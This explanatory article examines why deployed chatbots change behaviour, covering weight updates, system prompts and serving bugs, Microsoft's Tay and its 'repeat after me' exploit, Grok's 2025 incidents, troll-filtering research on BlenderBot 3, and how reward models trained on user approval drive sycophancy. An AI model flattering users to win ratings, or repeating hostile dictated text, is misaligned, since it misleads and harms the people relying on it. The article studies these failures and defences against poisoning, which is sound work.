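# Behaviour shifts from weight updates after release: Tay, silent model revisions and the 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

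## What a weight update changes in a deployed model

A large language model is a program that continues text, and its weights are the numbers inside it that are set during training. Every user of a given version shares the same weights. Developers of assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok can change the weights after release, either by retraining the model on fresh data or users' ratings or by replacing it with a different model under the same name. Both kinds of change are called weight updates here. After an update, the same request with the same history may get a different sort of answer. In two well-known episodes, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after it began posting abuse, and OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the new version flattered users and encouraged impulsive decisions.

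Behaviour also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with the weights, and users find the two hard to separate. The difficulty comes from the way an assistant produces a sentence. Software cuts the incoming text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model combines the tokens with its weights and arrives at a score for every token in its vocabulary. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard rule for turning scores into probabilities:

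P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature. Raising the temperature makes the choice more random. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

Suppose a model is choosing between two words to start its reply, with scores of 2 and 1, at a temperature of 1. It picks the higher-scoring word about 73 percent of the time. If retraining raises the other word's score by one point, each word comes up half the time for everyone who sends that text. But the scores depend on the text as well as the weights, so an extra sentence in the developer's instructions could raise that score by the same amount. A fault in the sampling step could also produce the even split without changing either score. The replies alone would not show a user which of these had happened.

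### What surrounds the weights

| Part | What it is | Whom a change reaches | Does a new conversation clear it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Numbers that training sets | Everyone on that version | No |
| System prompt | The developer's standing text instructions, placed before the user's message | Everyone who uses that product | No |
| Conversation context | The messages so far, with any files or search results | One conversation | Yes |
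| Stored memory | Notes from earlier conversations that software adds to new ones | One user | No, unless the user also empties the memory |
| Retrieved documents | Web pages or posts that software fetches for a request | Anyone whose request brings them up | Not if the next search returns them again |
| Routing | Software that picks which model or server answers | The requests that it redirects | Not reliably |
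| Serving software and hardware | The drawing of tokens, safety filters, chips, numerical precision | Requests that pass through the altered machines | Not reliably |

A change in one of the other rows can be as noticeable as retraining. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints about Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to three such changes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. On 26 March, it shipped code meant to drop old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made the code drop reasoning again on every later turn, so the model kept working without any record of why it had made its earlier edits. On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt capping the length of replies, and a later test of that line showed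 a 3 percent drop on one evaluation. Users reported that the tool had become less intelligent and more forgetful. Customers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected.

Changes of this kind are routine. OpenAI's API *Changelog* records a speed-up of roughly 40 percent for GPT-5.2 on 3 February 2026, with the weights unchanged. On 13 March OpenAI fixed a bug in the component that encodes images for GPT-5.4 and told customers that some image tasks might improve. OpenAI did not say in that entry whether the weights had changed.

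### The marks of a weight update

A weight update persists after a conversation is cleared or the memory is emptied, because the weights are stored separately from both. It affects every user of that version at once, and it can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. The developer can undo it by restoring an old checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training. Outsiders can observe only some of this.

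Persistence is the easiest to check. If the new behaviour also appears in a fresh account, the user can rule out conversation history and memory as causes. A new system prompt could still be the cause, since it also applies to every new conversation.

It takes more people to establish how far a change reaches, and gradual rollouts make this harder. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes moving ChatGPT to the new GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April. The company's usual process also includes an earlier A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version. During the test or the rollout, two people can truthfully report different behaviour from what appears to be the same model. A system prompt is specific to a product, but a model version has the same weights wherever it is used. So if an app's behaviour shifts while the same fixed version behaves as before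 when a programmer queries it directly, the product is the more likely cause.

Training can have side effects because fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) typically alters all of a model's weights, whatever the purpose of the training. Chauvin and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning in one domain changed answers in others. The GPT-4o update is an example from a deployed product. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, and its early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. An outsider can notice such a side effect but can't know it was unintended without knowing what the developer was trying to do.

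Only the developer can test decisively whether a weight update caused a change in behaviour, by restoring the old weights and leaving everything else alone. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI first changed the system prompt, late on Sunday 27 April, which it described as a quick way to mitigate much of the harm. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The new prompt could reduce the behaviour that training had introduced, but OpenAI still judged that it needed the old weights. Users who see the old behaviour return cannot tell from that alone whether the developer restored the weights or removed a bad instruction.

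Anyone can download a model with open weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that a user with enough computing power can then run a known version. That user can keep the weights fixed while varying everything else. With a closed model, only the company knows which checkpoint its servers have loaded.

### Names and routes

Software sends requests to a hosted model at an address called an endpoint, and usually specifies the model by name. Some names denote snapshots, which are versions the provider means to keep fixed under a dated or numbered name. Others are aliases, which the provider may point at a newer version. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common defects in software that uses language models, contrasts the alias `gpt-4o` with the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` and classes reliance on the alias as a defect. *From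 Mutation to Medication* (2026), a study of clinical language models, used undated aliases, and its researchers could not find out afterwards which snapshots had answered.

A model's name does not always show whether it is a snapshot or an alias. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) noted that `claude-opus-4-7` carries no date and warned that the model behind it could change without notice. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, however, dateless names from the Claude 4.6 generation on are snapshots. The older `claude-sonnet-4-5`, which looks much the same, is an alias. Anthropic promises not to update a snapshot's weights or configuration, though customers largely have to take the promise about the weights on trust. The promise does not cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the software that samples tokens.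 If customers notice unexpected differences under a stable name, Anthropic says a change in this infrastructure is the most likely cause.

New weights reach users by three routes. One is online learning, in which the developer frequently updates the weights from live interactions while the system is in use. People often describe Tay this way, though how much of its behaviour came from learning is a separate question.

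Periodic post-training is slower. Post-training turns a raw text-predictor into an assistant, first by fine-tuning it on good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's responses and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI reported five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT focused on personality and helpfulness in the year after May 2024. Each involved new post-training, and the company often tested many small adjustments separately before merging them into one model.

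Finally, a provider can replace a model without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (2026), a survey of nine providers, describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered several model versions in turn under the name `deepseek-chat` since May 2024. A company that only hosts a model can do the same. According to *ContextEcho* (2026), the hosting firm Together AI served the V3-0324 weights from March 2025 at an endpoint called DeepSeek-V3.

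The routes overlap in practice. OpenAI produced the April 2025 weights by periodic post-training, then substituted them for the previous weights in ChatGPT under the same name, GPT-4o. The route affects how a developer repairs a bad update. A company that replaces one version with another has an obvious earlier version to restore, while one that updates continuously must first work out when the problem began.

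### Grok in 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on his social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without any prompting in that direction. xAI apologized and blamed an update to a "code path" upstream of the bot, which it called "independent of the underlying language model" (quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025).

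According to the longer statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update brought outdated instructions back into use at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and they stayed live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers then ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered, and singled out three passages. One described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". When the posts Grok retrieved from a thread already contained hate speech, these instructions led it to follow the tone and repeat the hate.

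This is the right kind of experiment because it holds the weights fixed and varies the text, but xAI ran it on its own product, and outsiders had little to check it against. What they could see was consistent with retraining. The behaviour appeared suddenly, for many users, in fresh conversations, and stopped when the company intervened. Musk had announced a significantly improved Grok only days before. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that over the same holiday weekend xAI had changed Grok's public instructions to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, which gave observers a second plausible explanation. They could not see the cause that xAI eventually named. The software developer Simon Willison looked for the "politically correct" line in the history of prompts that xAI had published and did not find it.

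Earlier in the year, outsiders had found the cause of one change in Grok's behaviour themselves. Fortune (2025) reported that in February users read Grok's system prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed it and blamed a recent hire. The company had released a new model, Grok 3, only the week before, so users who couldn't read the prompt might naturally have suspected a change in the weights. In May, Grok kept bringing up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI attributed this to an unauthorized change to the prompt on 14 May and promised, in a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, to publish Grok's prompts from then on. The line missing in July shows that this promise could not be fully relied on.

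The change on 7 July may have been "independent of the model", but the behaviour as a whole cannot have been, because an instruction only shifts the scores that the weights produce. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that he was not surprised, given that such models start out training on unfiltered text from the internet. On that view, the new instructions drew out something already in the model.

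### Anthropic's three faults

The faults that Anthropic disclosed in September 2025 were at a lower level, in the infrastructure that runs the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them in unusual detail.

From 5 August, Anthropic's routing software mistakenly sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, at first 0.8 percent, to servers set up for a forthcoming version of the service that could accept much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its machines increased the number of misrouted requests, which reached 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic attributed the problems solely to infrastructure bugs, but did not specify whether the long-text servers held exactly the same weights.

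A second fault began on 25 August and came from a misconfiguration on one type of chip. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer.

The third is the clearest case of correct weights producing wrong output. Before drawing a token, the software shortlists the most likely candidates. In December 2024 the engineers found that the top candidate sometimes vanished because different steps of the calculation ran at different numerical precision and ranked different tokens first, so they added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in the fast, approximate method of making the shortlist. This method returned completely wrong results for certain combinations of settings. The failure also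 depended on factors such as which operations ran beforehand and whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Users had no good way to tell this misrouting from a change in the model's weights. Routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too. One user could therefore see a lasting decline while a colleague saw nothing wrong, as could also happen in an A/B test of new weights. About 30 percent of Claude Code users in the period had at least one message misrouted. Some users suspected Anthropic of deliberately degrading the model to save money, which the company had already denied in an incident notice that Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September.

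Misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service but stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's. New weights for Sonnet 4 would normally have gone to all the platforms, so a customer who ran the same prompts on each might have suspected the servers rather than the weights. This would have been hard for a customer to work out, since even Anthropic's staff, who had full access to the system, didn't open the investigation that found the bugs until late August, after complaints began early that month. Their standard evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read.

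Complaints can also increase when nothing in the system has changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that people judge the same model more harshly as their standards rise. To isolate that effect, the study compared only models with fixed versions, excluding 23 aliases. For each model in use for three months or more, it also checked whether answers had grown longer or shorter, because a new system prompt or output limit would usually change answer length even if the weights stayed the same.

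## Tay in 2016: what it learned from users and what it only repeated

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and shut it down within about 16 hours, after it had praised Hitler and insulted people by name. The surviving evidence indicates that users dictated many of the worst posts, which Tay repeated. The usual explanation is that users retrained Tay, which would make it an early example of online learning, but the evidence does not show whether its weights changed at all.

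### From launch to shutdown

Microsoft designed Tay to imitate a 19-year-old American woman and to amuse people aged 18 to 24. The company already ran a similar bot in China, XiaoIce, with about 40 million users. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) presents Tay as a test of whether the idea would work in a very different culture. According to press coverage quoted in *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post by the security writer Davi Ottenheimer on his blog flyingpenguin, Tay's responses came from public data and improvisational comedians helped with the design. Microsoft promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", in a pitch reprinted in Ingram's *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (2016).

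The most detailed timeline comes from Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, on his blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11 a.m. on launch day, users of /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan, started a thread about Tay. For several hours they tried to provoke it more or less at random, with no sign that they knew how it worked. At about 4:50 p.m. a Twitter user discovered a command by chance. Anyone who told Tay "repeat after me" could then send it a sentence, which Tay would post under its own name. Five minutes later, instructions and a demonstration appeared on 4chan. As Ottenheimer pointed out, a screenshot showing only Tay's final post made the repeated sentence look like Tay's own opinion.

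Microsoft began deleting Tay's posts and then suspended the account. Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times by then, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft Research, apologized on 25 March and wrote that Tay would return only when the company could better anticipate malicious users. Five days later, Microsoft accidentally re-released it during testing. Tay posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Because each post mentioned Tay's own username, the messages reached the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took the bot down again and released a successor, Zo, that December.

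### What Microsoft said about the cause

Microsoft gave more than one explanation. On 24 March it told Business Insider, in a statement Ingram quoted, that Tay was a machine learning project and that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". The same day a spokesperson blamed users who had set out "to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. In his apology, Lee described a coordinated attack on "a vulnerability in Tay", which he did not specify, and a critical oversight in preparing for that specific attack.

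The first statement describes the abuse as a by-product of learning. A specific vulnerability that engineers were "hard at work" repairing sounds more like a function that users had misused, such as "repeat after me". But "specific vulnerability" could also describe a learning system that accepted whatever hostile users fed it.

Microsoft expected Tay to improve with use. Lee wrote that the team wanted a wider audience because, with more interaction, it expected to learn more and "for the AI to get better and better". He did not say whether the software would adjust itself within hours or developers would retrain it later from saved conversations. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016) quotes a longer version of the slogan on Tay's website, which said the experience could become "more personalized for you". Storing notes about each user would be enough to do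 that, without changing the shared weights.

### The case for dictation

In the original version of his post, Thomas wrote that dictated text entered Tay's language system, where it became available for later replies, and that the trolls strengthened it by continuing to talk to Tay in the same terms. He then looked for later posts that reused the dictated text, found none, and withdrew the claim in an update. As far as he could tell, Tay repeated each sentence once, on command, and users spread the results.

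Thomas blamed poor quality control. The "repeat after me" command seemed to him too blunt to have emerged from a system trained on chat, so he guessed that a developer had written it as a rule and nobody had removed it before launch. A reader replied that chatbots of the late 1990s written in AIML, a language for scripting a bot's answers, had a similar feature. Thomas then found "repeat after me" in the AIML files for ALICE, an older open-source chatbot, and argued in a later post that Tay used ALICE or something like it. He inferred this from matching behaviour and acknowledged that he had never seen Tay's code. Wikipedia's article treats it as unknown whether Microsoft built the command in or Tay picked it up.

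Other replies also suggest hand-written rules. Tay gave safe, canned answers about Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014. It also gave several people almost identical answers about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in gaming, so a Washington Post reporter suspected that staff were editing its tweets. Hand-written rules or staff edits could change Tay's replies on a subject, or keep them the same, without any training.

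Ottenheimer went further than Thomas, writing that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that the cause was "almost always dictation". Readers cannot check the proportion because he published only a small sample, which he called non-random. The Verge also searched Tay's tweets and concluded more cautiously that many of the nastiest came from copying users, while some of the stranger ones appeared unprompted. In one of the worst replies, which did not involve the command, Tay answered "It was made up" when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened.

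### Replies that nobody dictated

Thomas looked most closely at an unprompted reply about the comedian Ricky Gervais. A user asked whether Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas found the thread in Google's cache and confirmed that the reply did not follow a "repeat after me" request.

He thought a language system drawing on a large body of text could have produced the sentence by itself. Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism often appear together in online arguments, and the software had combined them in a sentence about Gervais where they made no sense. With other associations, the same sentence pattern might have had Gervais learning religion from Jesus. If Microsoft had filtered the source text badly, Tay could have given this answer as soon as it went online. This explanation is plausible, but it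 doesn't rule out learning, because a phrase Tay had picked up from a troll earlier that day might look just the same. Distinguishing the two would require Tay's answer to the same question at launch.

Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, wrote in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot* that Tay cut up text from its conversations and reassembled it in replies and tweets. He was reluctant to call this learning, and he didn't give a source for his description. If it is right, users could have changed what Tay said to strangers by adding phrases to a shared stock, and Microsoft could have undone the damage by deleting those phrases.

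A comment under Thomas's post supports the same view. Its writer insisted that Tay was a search engine with no AI in it, and claimed to have worked on Tay at Microsoft Research at a fairly early stage before leaving in disagreement with the project's direction. Thomas found this believable, but the comment contains no proof of who wrote it. Even a real early developer might not have known what Microsoft eventually launched.

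### What would make it a weight update

To count Tay as a case of changed weights, someone would have to show that trained weights produced its replies, that Microsoft's software adjusted those weights using conversations from 23 March before the shutdown, and that the adjustment caused the offensive replies. Only Microsoft could settle this, by comparing the launch weights with the final ones while holding everything else constant. Its public statements don't describe Tay's architecture or any training that day, and outsiders have had to rely on deleted tweets, cached threads and screenshots that trolls selected.

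Thomas accepted that users could corrupt a chatbot, and he quoted a developer on the programmers' forum Hacker News who reported that his own bot had become "casually racist" a day or two after he switched it on. The developer read the logs and traced the problem to one vitriolic user. Months later the bot was much better, though it still occasionally produced something racist. With similar logs for Tay, we could tell whether it had reused what users taught it, but not whether the text had gone into its weights or into a database.

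On the public evidence, many of Tay's worst posts, and probably most, repeated text that users had dictated. Some offensive replies had another source, which could have been the original data, stored phrases or training that day, though nothing published shows that it was training.

### How Tay became a case of data poisoning

Security catalogues nevertheless record as fact that Tay learned from its users. MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, lists the episode as "Tay Poisoning" and classifies the technique as data poisoning. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data* defines this as tampering with the data or labels used by an AI model to plant weaknesses in models trained on them.

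According to the ATLAS entry, Tay used its Twitter conversations with users as training data. In this account, adversaries used "repeat after me" to skew that dataset towards racist language, which Tay then learned to generate and repeated, unprompted, to innocent users. Thomas also claimed that the command had affected the dataset, but withdrew the claim for lack of evidence.

MITRE names Microsoft as the reporter of the incident, but the entry cites only public sources: Microsoft's apology, a magazine article from the engineering society IEEE and entries in two incident databases. The apology does not mention training data. An older version of the entry, on the *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix (the forerunner of ATLAS), already attributed the incident to poisoned training data but mentioned neither "repeat after me" nor unprompted repetition. The entry has since become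 more specific, but its references don't make clear what new evidence supports the added detail.

Poisoned data also has no effect on a model until someone trains on it. By the evening of 23 March, abuse could have filled Tay's logs and made them unfit for training a future version without changing the weights Tay was running on. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers a separate category, attacks on a model's input, and describes them as planting instructions or preferences in an agent's memory or conversation thread. The category applies to agents built on large language models, which Tay was not, but it is a closer analogy than data poisoning if Hammond was right about the stored phrases.

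The repair depends on what caused the bad output. A developer can delete a "repeat after me" rule in minutes and purge a store of phrases nearly as fast. To undo bad training, the developer has to restore an earlier checkpoint and then find a way to keep the same users from spoiling the next round of training.

Later writers have mostly kept the simpler version. The consultancy Deloitte says a data-poisoning attack let trolls "retrain" Tay. A July 2026 memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS, 2026) puts Tay first among prominent real-world poisoning cases, ahead of a pro-Russian propaganda network and attacks on web-scale datasets.

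### BlenderBot 3 and its trolls

Tay came to stand for the risk that users will corrupt a chatbot through its training data. Whether or not this happened to Tay, developers who train on public conversations face that risk, because an attacker can supply training data just by talking to the bot, without access to their servers. Meta studied the problem openly with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with up to 175 billion weights, which it opened to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022.

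BlenderBot 3 is also a useful comparison for Tay because Meta explained when training took place. Meyer (2022), in *It is painful to see some of these offensive responses*, reported that the bot became offensive almost as soon as it was available. But Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, state in a footnote that the model was "not updated online" and that training on users' conversations would happen in successive large batches. Its first offensive answers therefore cannot have come from training on those users' conversations. They could have come from its original training text (which included Reddit discussions), the web pages it searched or the conversation itself. So how quickly Tay went wrong is weak evidence that it was learning.

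The number of bad answers was small relative to the traffic. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reported that users had flagged 0.11 percent of 260,000 bot messages as inappropriate. That is roughly 290 messages, which still leaves plenty for people to screenshot. Only a quarter of participants gave any feedback, so the true number of inappropriate messages may have been higher.

Users of Meta's chatbot could mark each message with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs down, the bot asked for a reason, apologized and sometimes asked what it should have said. A separate classifier checked both the user's message and the bot's planned answer, and the bot changed the subject if either looked unsafe. Meta planned to train on the feedback, so the researchers paid crowdworkers to check its quality. The crowdworkers agreed with 70 percent of users' likes and 79 percent of their dislikes. They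 judged 31 percent of users' messages to be poor, and 42 percent of those poor messages to be rude or inappropriate. Users who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another.

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) built on this last pattern. Its benchmark, SafetyMix, simulates users who send messages and label each one safe or unsafe. "Helpers" label correctly, while ordinary "trolls" reverse the label 80 percent of the time. The researchers trained a small classifier on 200 of these messages, about ten from each user, and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled ones. Its error rate was 4 percent when all the users were helpers and 31 percent when half were trolls.

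The defences begin by looking for labels that seem wrong. The researchers split the training data into parts, train a model on all but one part, and have it predict the labels in the part left out. A disagreement between the prediction and the user's label counts against the example. The simplest methods discard individual examples, while others use the author's record as well. One of these, called Soft PURR, gives each message x the score

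score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g(x)

Here f(x) is the probability the model assigns to the label the user chose, and g(x) is the average of f over the same user's other messages. The researchers tune α, which sets the weight of f(x) relative to g(x), and the cutoff below which they discard a message.

Suppose two people label the same borderline message safe, the model gives that label a probability of 0.4, and α is 0.5. If the first person's other labels average 0.9 and the second person's average 0.2, their labels for this message score 0.65 and 0.3, respectively. With a cutoff of 0.5, the method keeps the first person's label and drops the second person's identical one.

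The table gives error rates from Ju and colleagues. "Gaslight trolls" send only unsafe messages that are hard to recognize, and always label them safe.

| Method | Helpers only | Half ordinary trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Drop suspicious examples | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Drop suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Drop suspicious users, then suspicious examples from the rest | 5% | 12% | 28% |
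| Soft PURR | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Remove all troll data, using the known answers | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Considering who wrote each message helped a lot against ordinary trolls, provided the method also looked at individual messages. Banning users outright was too crude, because part-time trolls supply some good data. Against gaslight trolls, every method in the table that had to guess who was a troll did worse than no filtering. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because the training data contains no correctly labelled examples of messages like theirs, so nothing contradicts the trolls.

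That failure matters outside the simulation because people chatting with a bot don't label their messages, and a system that learns to imitate them in effect treats everything they write as acceptable. The researchers noted that their real BlenderBot 3 data resembled the gaslight case for this reason. On 527 messages from 81 of those conversations, Soft PURR still found trolls more accurately than a method that judged each message alone, with help from a safety classifier trained beforehand on other data. This tested only detection. Ju and colleagues did not study repeated rounds of training, where errors might compound or correct themselves.

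Meta eventually trained on the public's conversations. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, by Xu, Ju and colleagues, describes BlenderBot 3x, an update based on more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. About 30 percent of participants had been adversarial or sent toxic messages. With help from crowdworkers, the team sorted the bot's past responses into good and bad, then trained the model to make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. In Meta's own evaluation, 94.4 percent of the new model's responses were good, compared with 85.3 percent for BlenderBot 3.

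The team also found the hostile conversations useful. BlenderBot 3 had responded inappropriately 0.6 percent of the time in ordinary conversations and up to 2.4 percent of the time in adversarial ones, so the conversations with trolls contained a higher share of the mistakes Meta wanted to correct. The new model could learn from the bot's responses, with the bad ones marked as bad, without learning to talk like the trolls.

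## How user feedback becomes a change in the weights

Before Meta trained on BlenderBot 3's conversations, crowdworkers helped it sort the bot's replies into good and bad. A popular assistant writes far more replies than people can sort, so a developer can instead let users rate replies by pressing a button, and use those ratings to train a second model to predict which replies users will like. The developer then trains the assistant to write replies that score well on those predictions. This makes the assistant better at writing replies that users rate highly, which only partly overlaps with being useful.

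### From a click to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta turned heart reactions into a training signal. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and they did so for about 0.1 percent of messages. The team assembled a million examples, each containing a reply and up to ten earlier turns of conversation, and labelled each example 1 if the reply had received a heart and 0 if it had not. Because hearts were so rare, the team raised the share of examples with hearts to 10 percent. It then trained a small language model to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart.

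A model like this is called a reward model. It takes a conversation and a possible reply and returns a number, the reward signal. Developers need one because a retrained assistant writes new replies, which no user has rated. When raters choose between two replies instead of marking one, developers often fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

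Here r is the score the model gives each reply. With two options, the formula is the same as the one for token probabilities at a temperature of 1, so a one-point lead again gives a probability of 73 percent.

Meta's reward model predicted heart reactions well. The team ran ten versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts, and the average predicted scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts those versions had produced in live A/B tests. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, since users tend not to react warmly to them. The labels were also crude, because a 0 could mean that the user disliked the reply, liked it without reacting or barely read it.

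### From a score to new weights

Developers usually combine several signals. OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules, as well as whether users like them, and its April 2025 update of GPT-4o added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)

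Here x is the conversation so far, y is the reply, and each w is the share the developer gives to one signal. (Developers call these shares weights too, but they are settings that a person chooses and are separate from the model's own weights.)

Reinforcement learning then uses this total to adjust the model's weights. The basic rule is the policy gradient:

θ ← θ + η (R(x, y) − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

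θ stands for the model's weights, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model with those weights writes reply y in conversation x. The gradient, ∇ log π, is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that probability fastest. The step size η is a small number, and b is a baseline, often the average score. If a reply scores above the baseline, the step makes it more likely. If it scores below, the step makes it less likely.

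Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a variant called GRPO, in which the model writes several replies to the same prompt and the software compares them with one another. In place of R − b, reply i gets

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Four replies that score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 get about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. So do four replies that score 0.72, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.68. A reward model with only a slight preference for agreement can therefore push as hard as one with a strong preference, if nothing else separates the replies.

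A model that pursued the reward alone could drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the assistant as it stood before this round of training. They maximize

E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the replies the new model writes, multiplied by a constant β. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one. If training reached the exact optimum, the probability of each reply would be

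π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this. The formula closely resembles the one for drawing tokens, with β in the place of temperature. It also shows that the result depends on two things, how likely the reference model was to write a reply and how well the reply scores.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A user shows an assistant a weak business plan, and the assistant can answer honestly or flatter. The honest reply scores 1.0 on the developer's primary signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs. The flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If thumbs have a share w and the primary signal has the remaining 1 − w, the totals are

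honest: 1.0(1 − w) + 0.4w = 1 − 0.6w

flattering: 0.7(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.7 + 0.2w

The two are equal when w is 0.375. Suppose the reference model was equally likely to write either reply, and β is 0.1.

| Share of thumbs (w) | Honest total | Flattering total | Probability of flattery after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 27% |
| 0.375 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 50% |
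| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 73% |

The second row comes from dividing the difference in totals, −0.1, by β, which gives −1. The odds of flattery are then exp(−1), or 0.37 to 1, which is a probability of 27 percent.

The assistant starts to flatter more often well before the flattering reply outscores the honest one. When thumbs ratings make up a quarter of the total score, the honest reply still scores higher, but the assistant flatters more than five times as often as it would without them. A developer who checked only which reply scored higher would miss this change.

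The result also depends on the reference model. If that model had been three times as likely to flatter as to be honest, a thumbs share of 0.25 would produce a model that flatters 52 percent of the time. Loosening the penalty makes the model follow the reward more closely, which can reduce or increase flattery. Lowering β to 0.05 cuts flattery from 27 to 12 percent when w is 0.25 but raises it from 73 to 88 percent when w is 0.5.

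Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and their β is the inverse of the one used here.) At the optimum, training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour has a positive covariance with exp(R/β) among the replies the reference model would write. When the training pressure is weak, sycophancy rises if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. Under strong pressure, sycophancy can rise even if agreeing replies score lower on average, because a few with extremely high scores can outweigh many that score poorly.

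### Why approval differs from benefit

A click records that one person liked one reply. Neither the people who click nor the conversations they click on are representative. According to Han and colleagues, hearts clustered in emotional conversations with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often left one as they said goodbye. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet and leaves without reacting has little influence on the signal, but the update will change the replies they get too.

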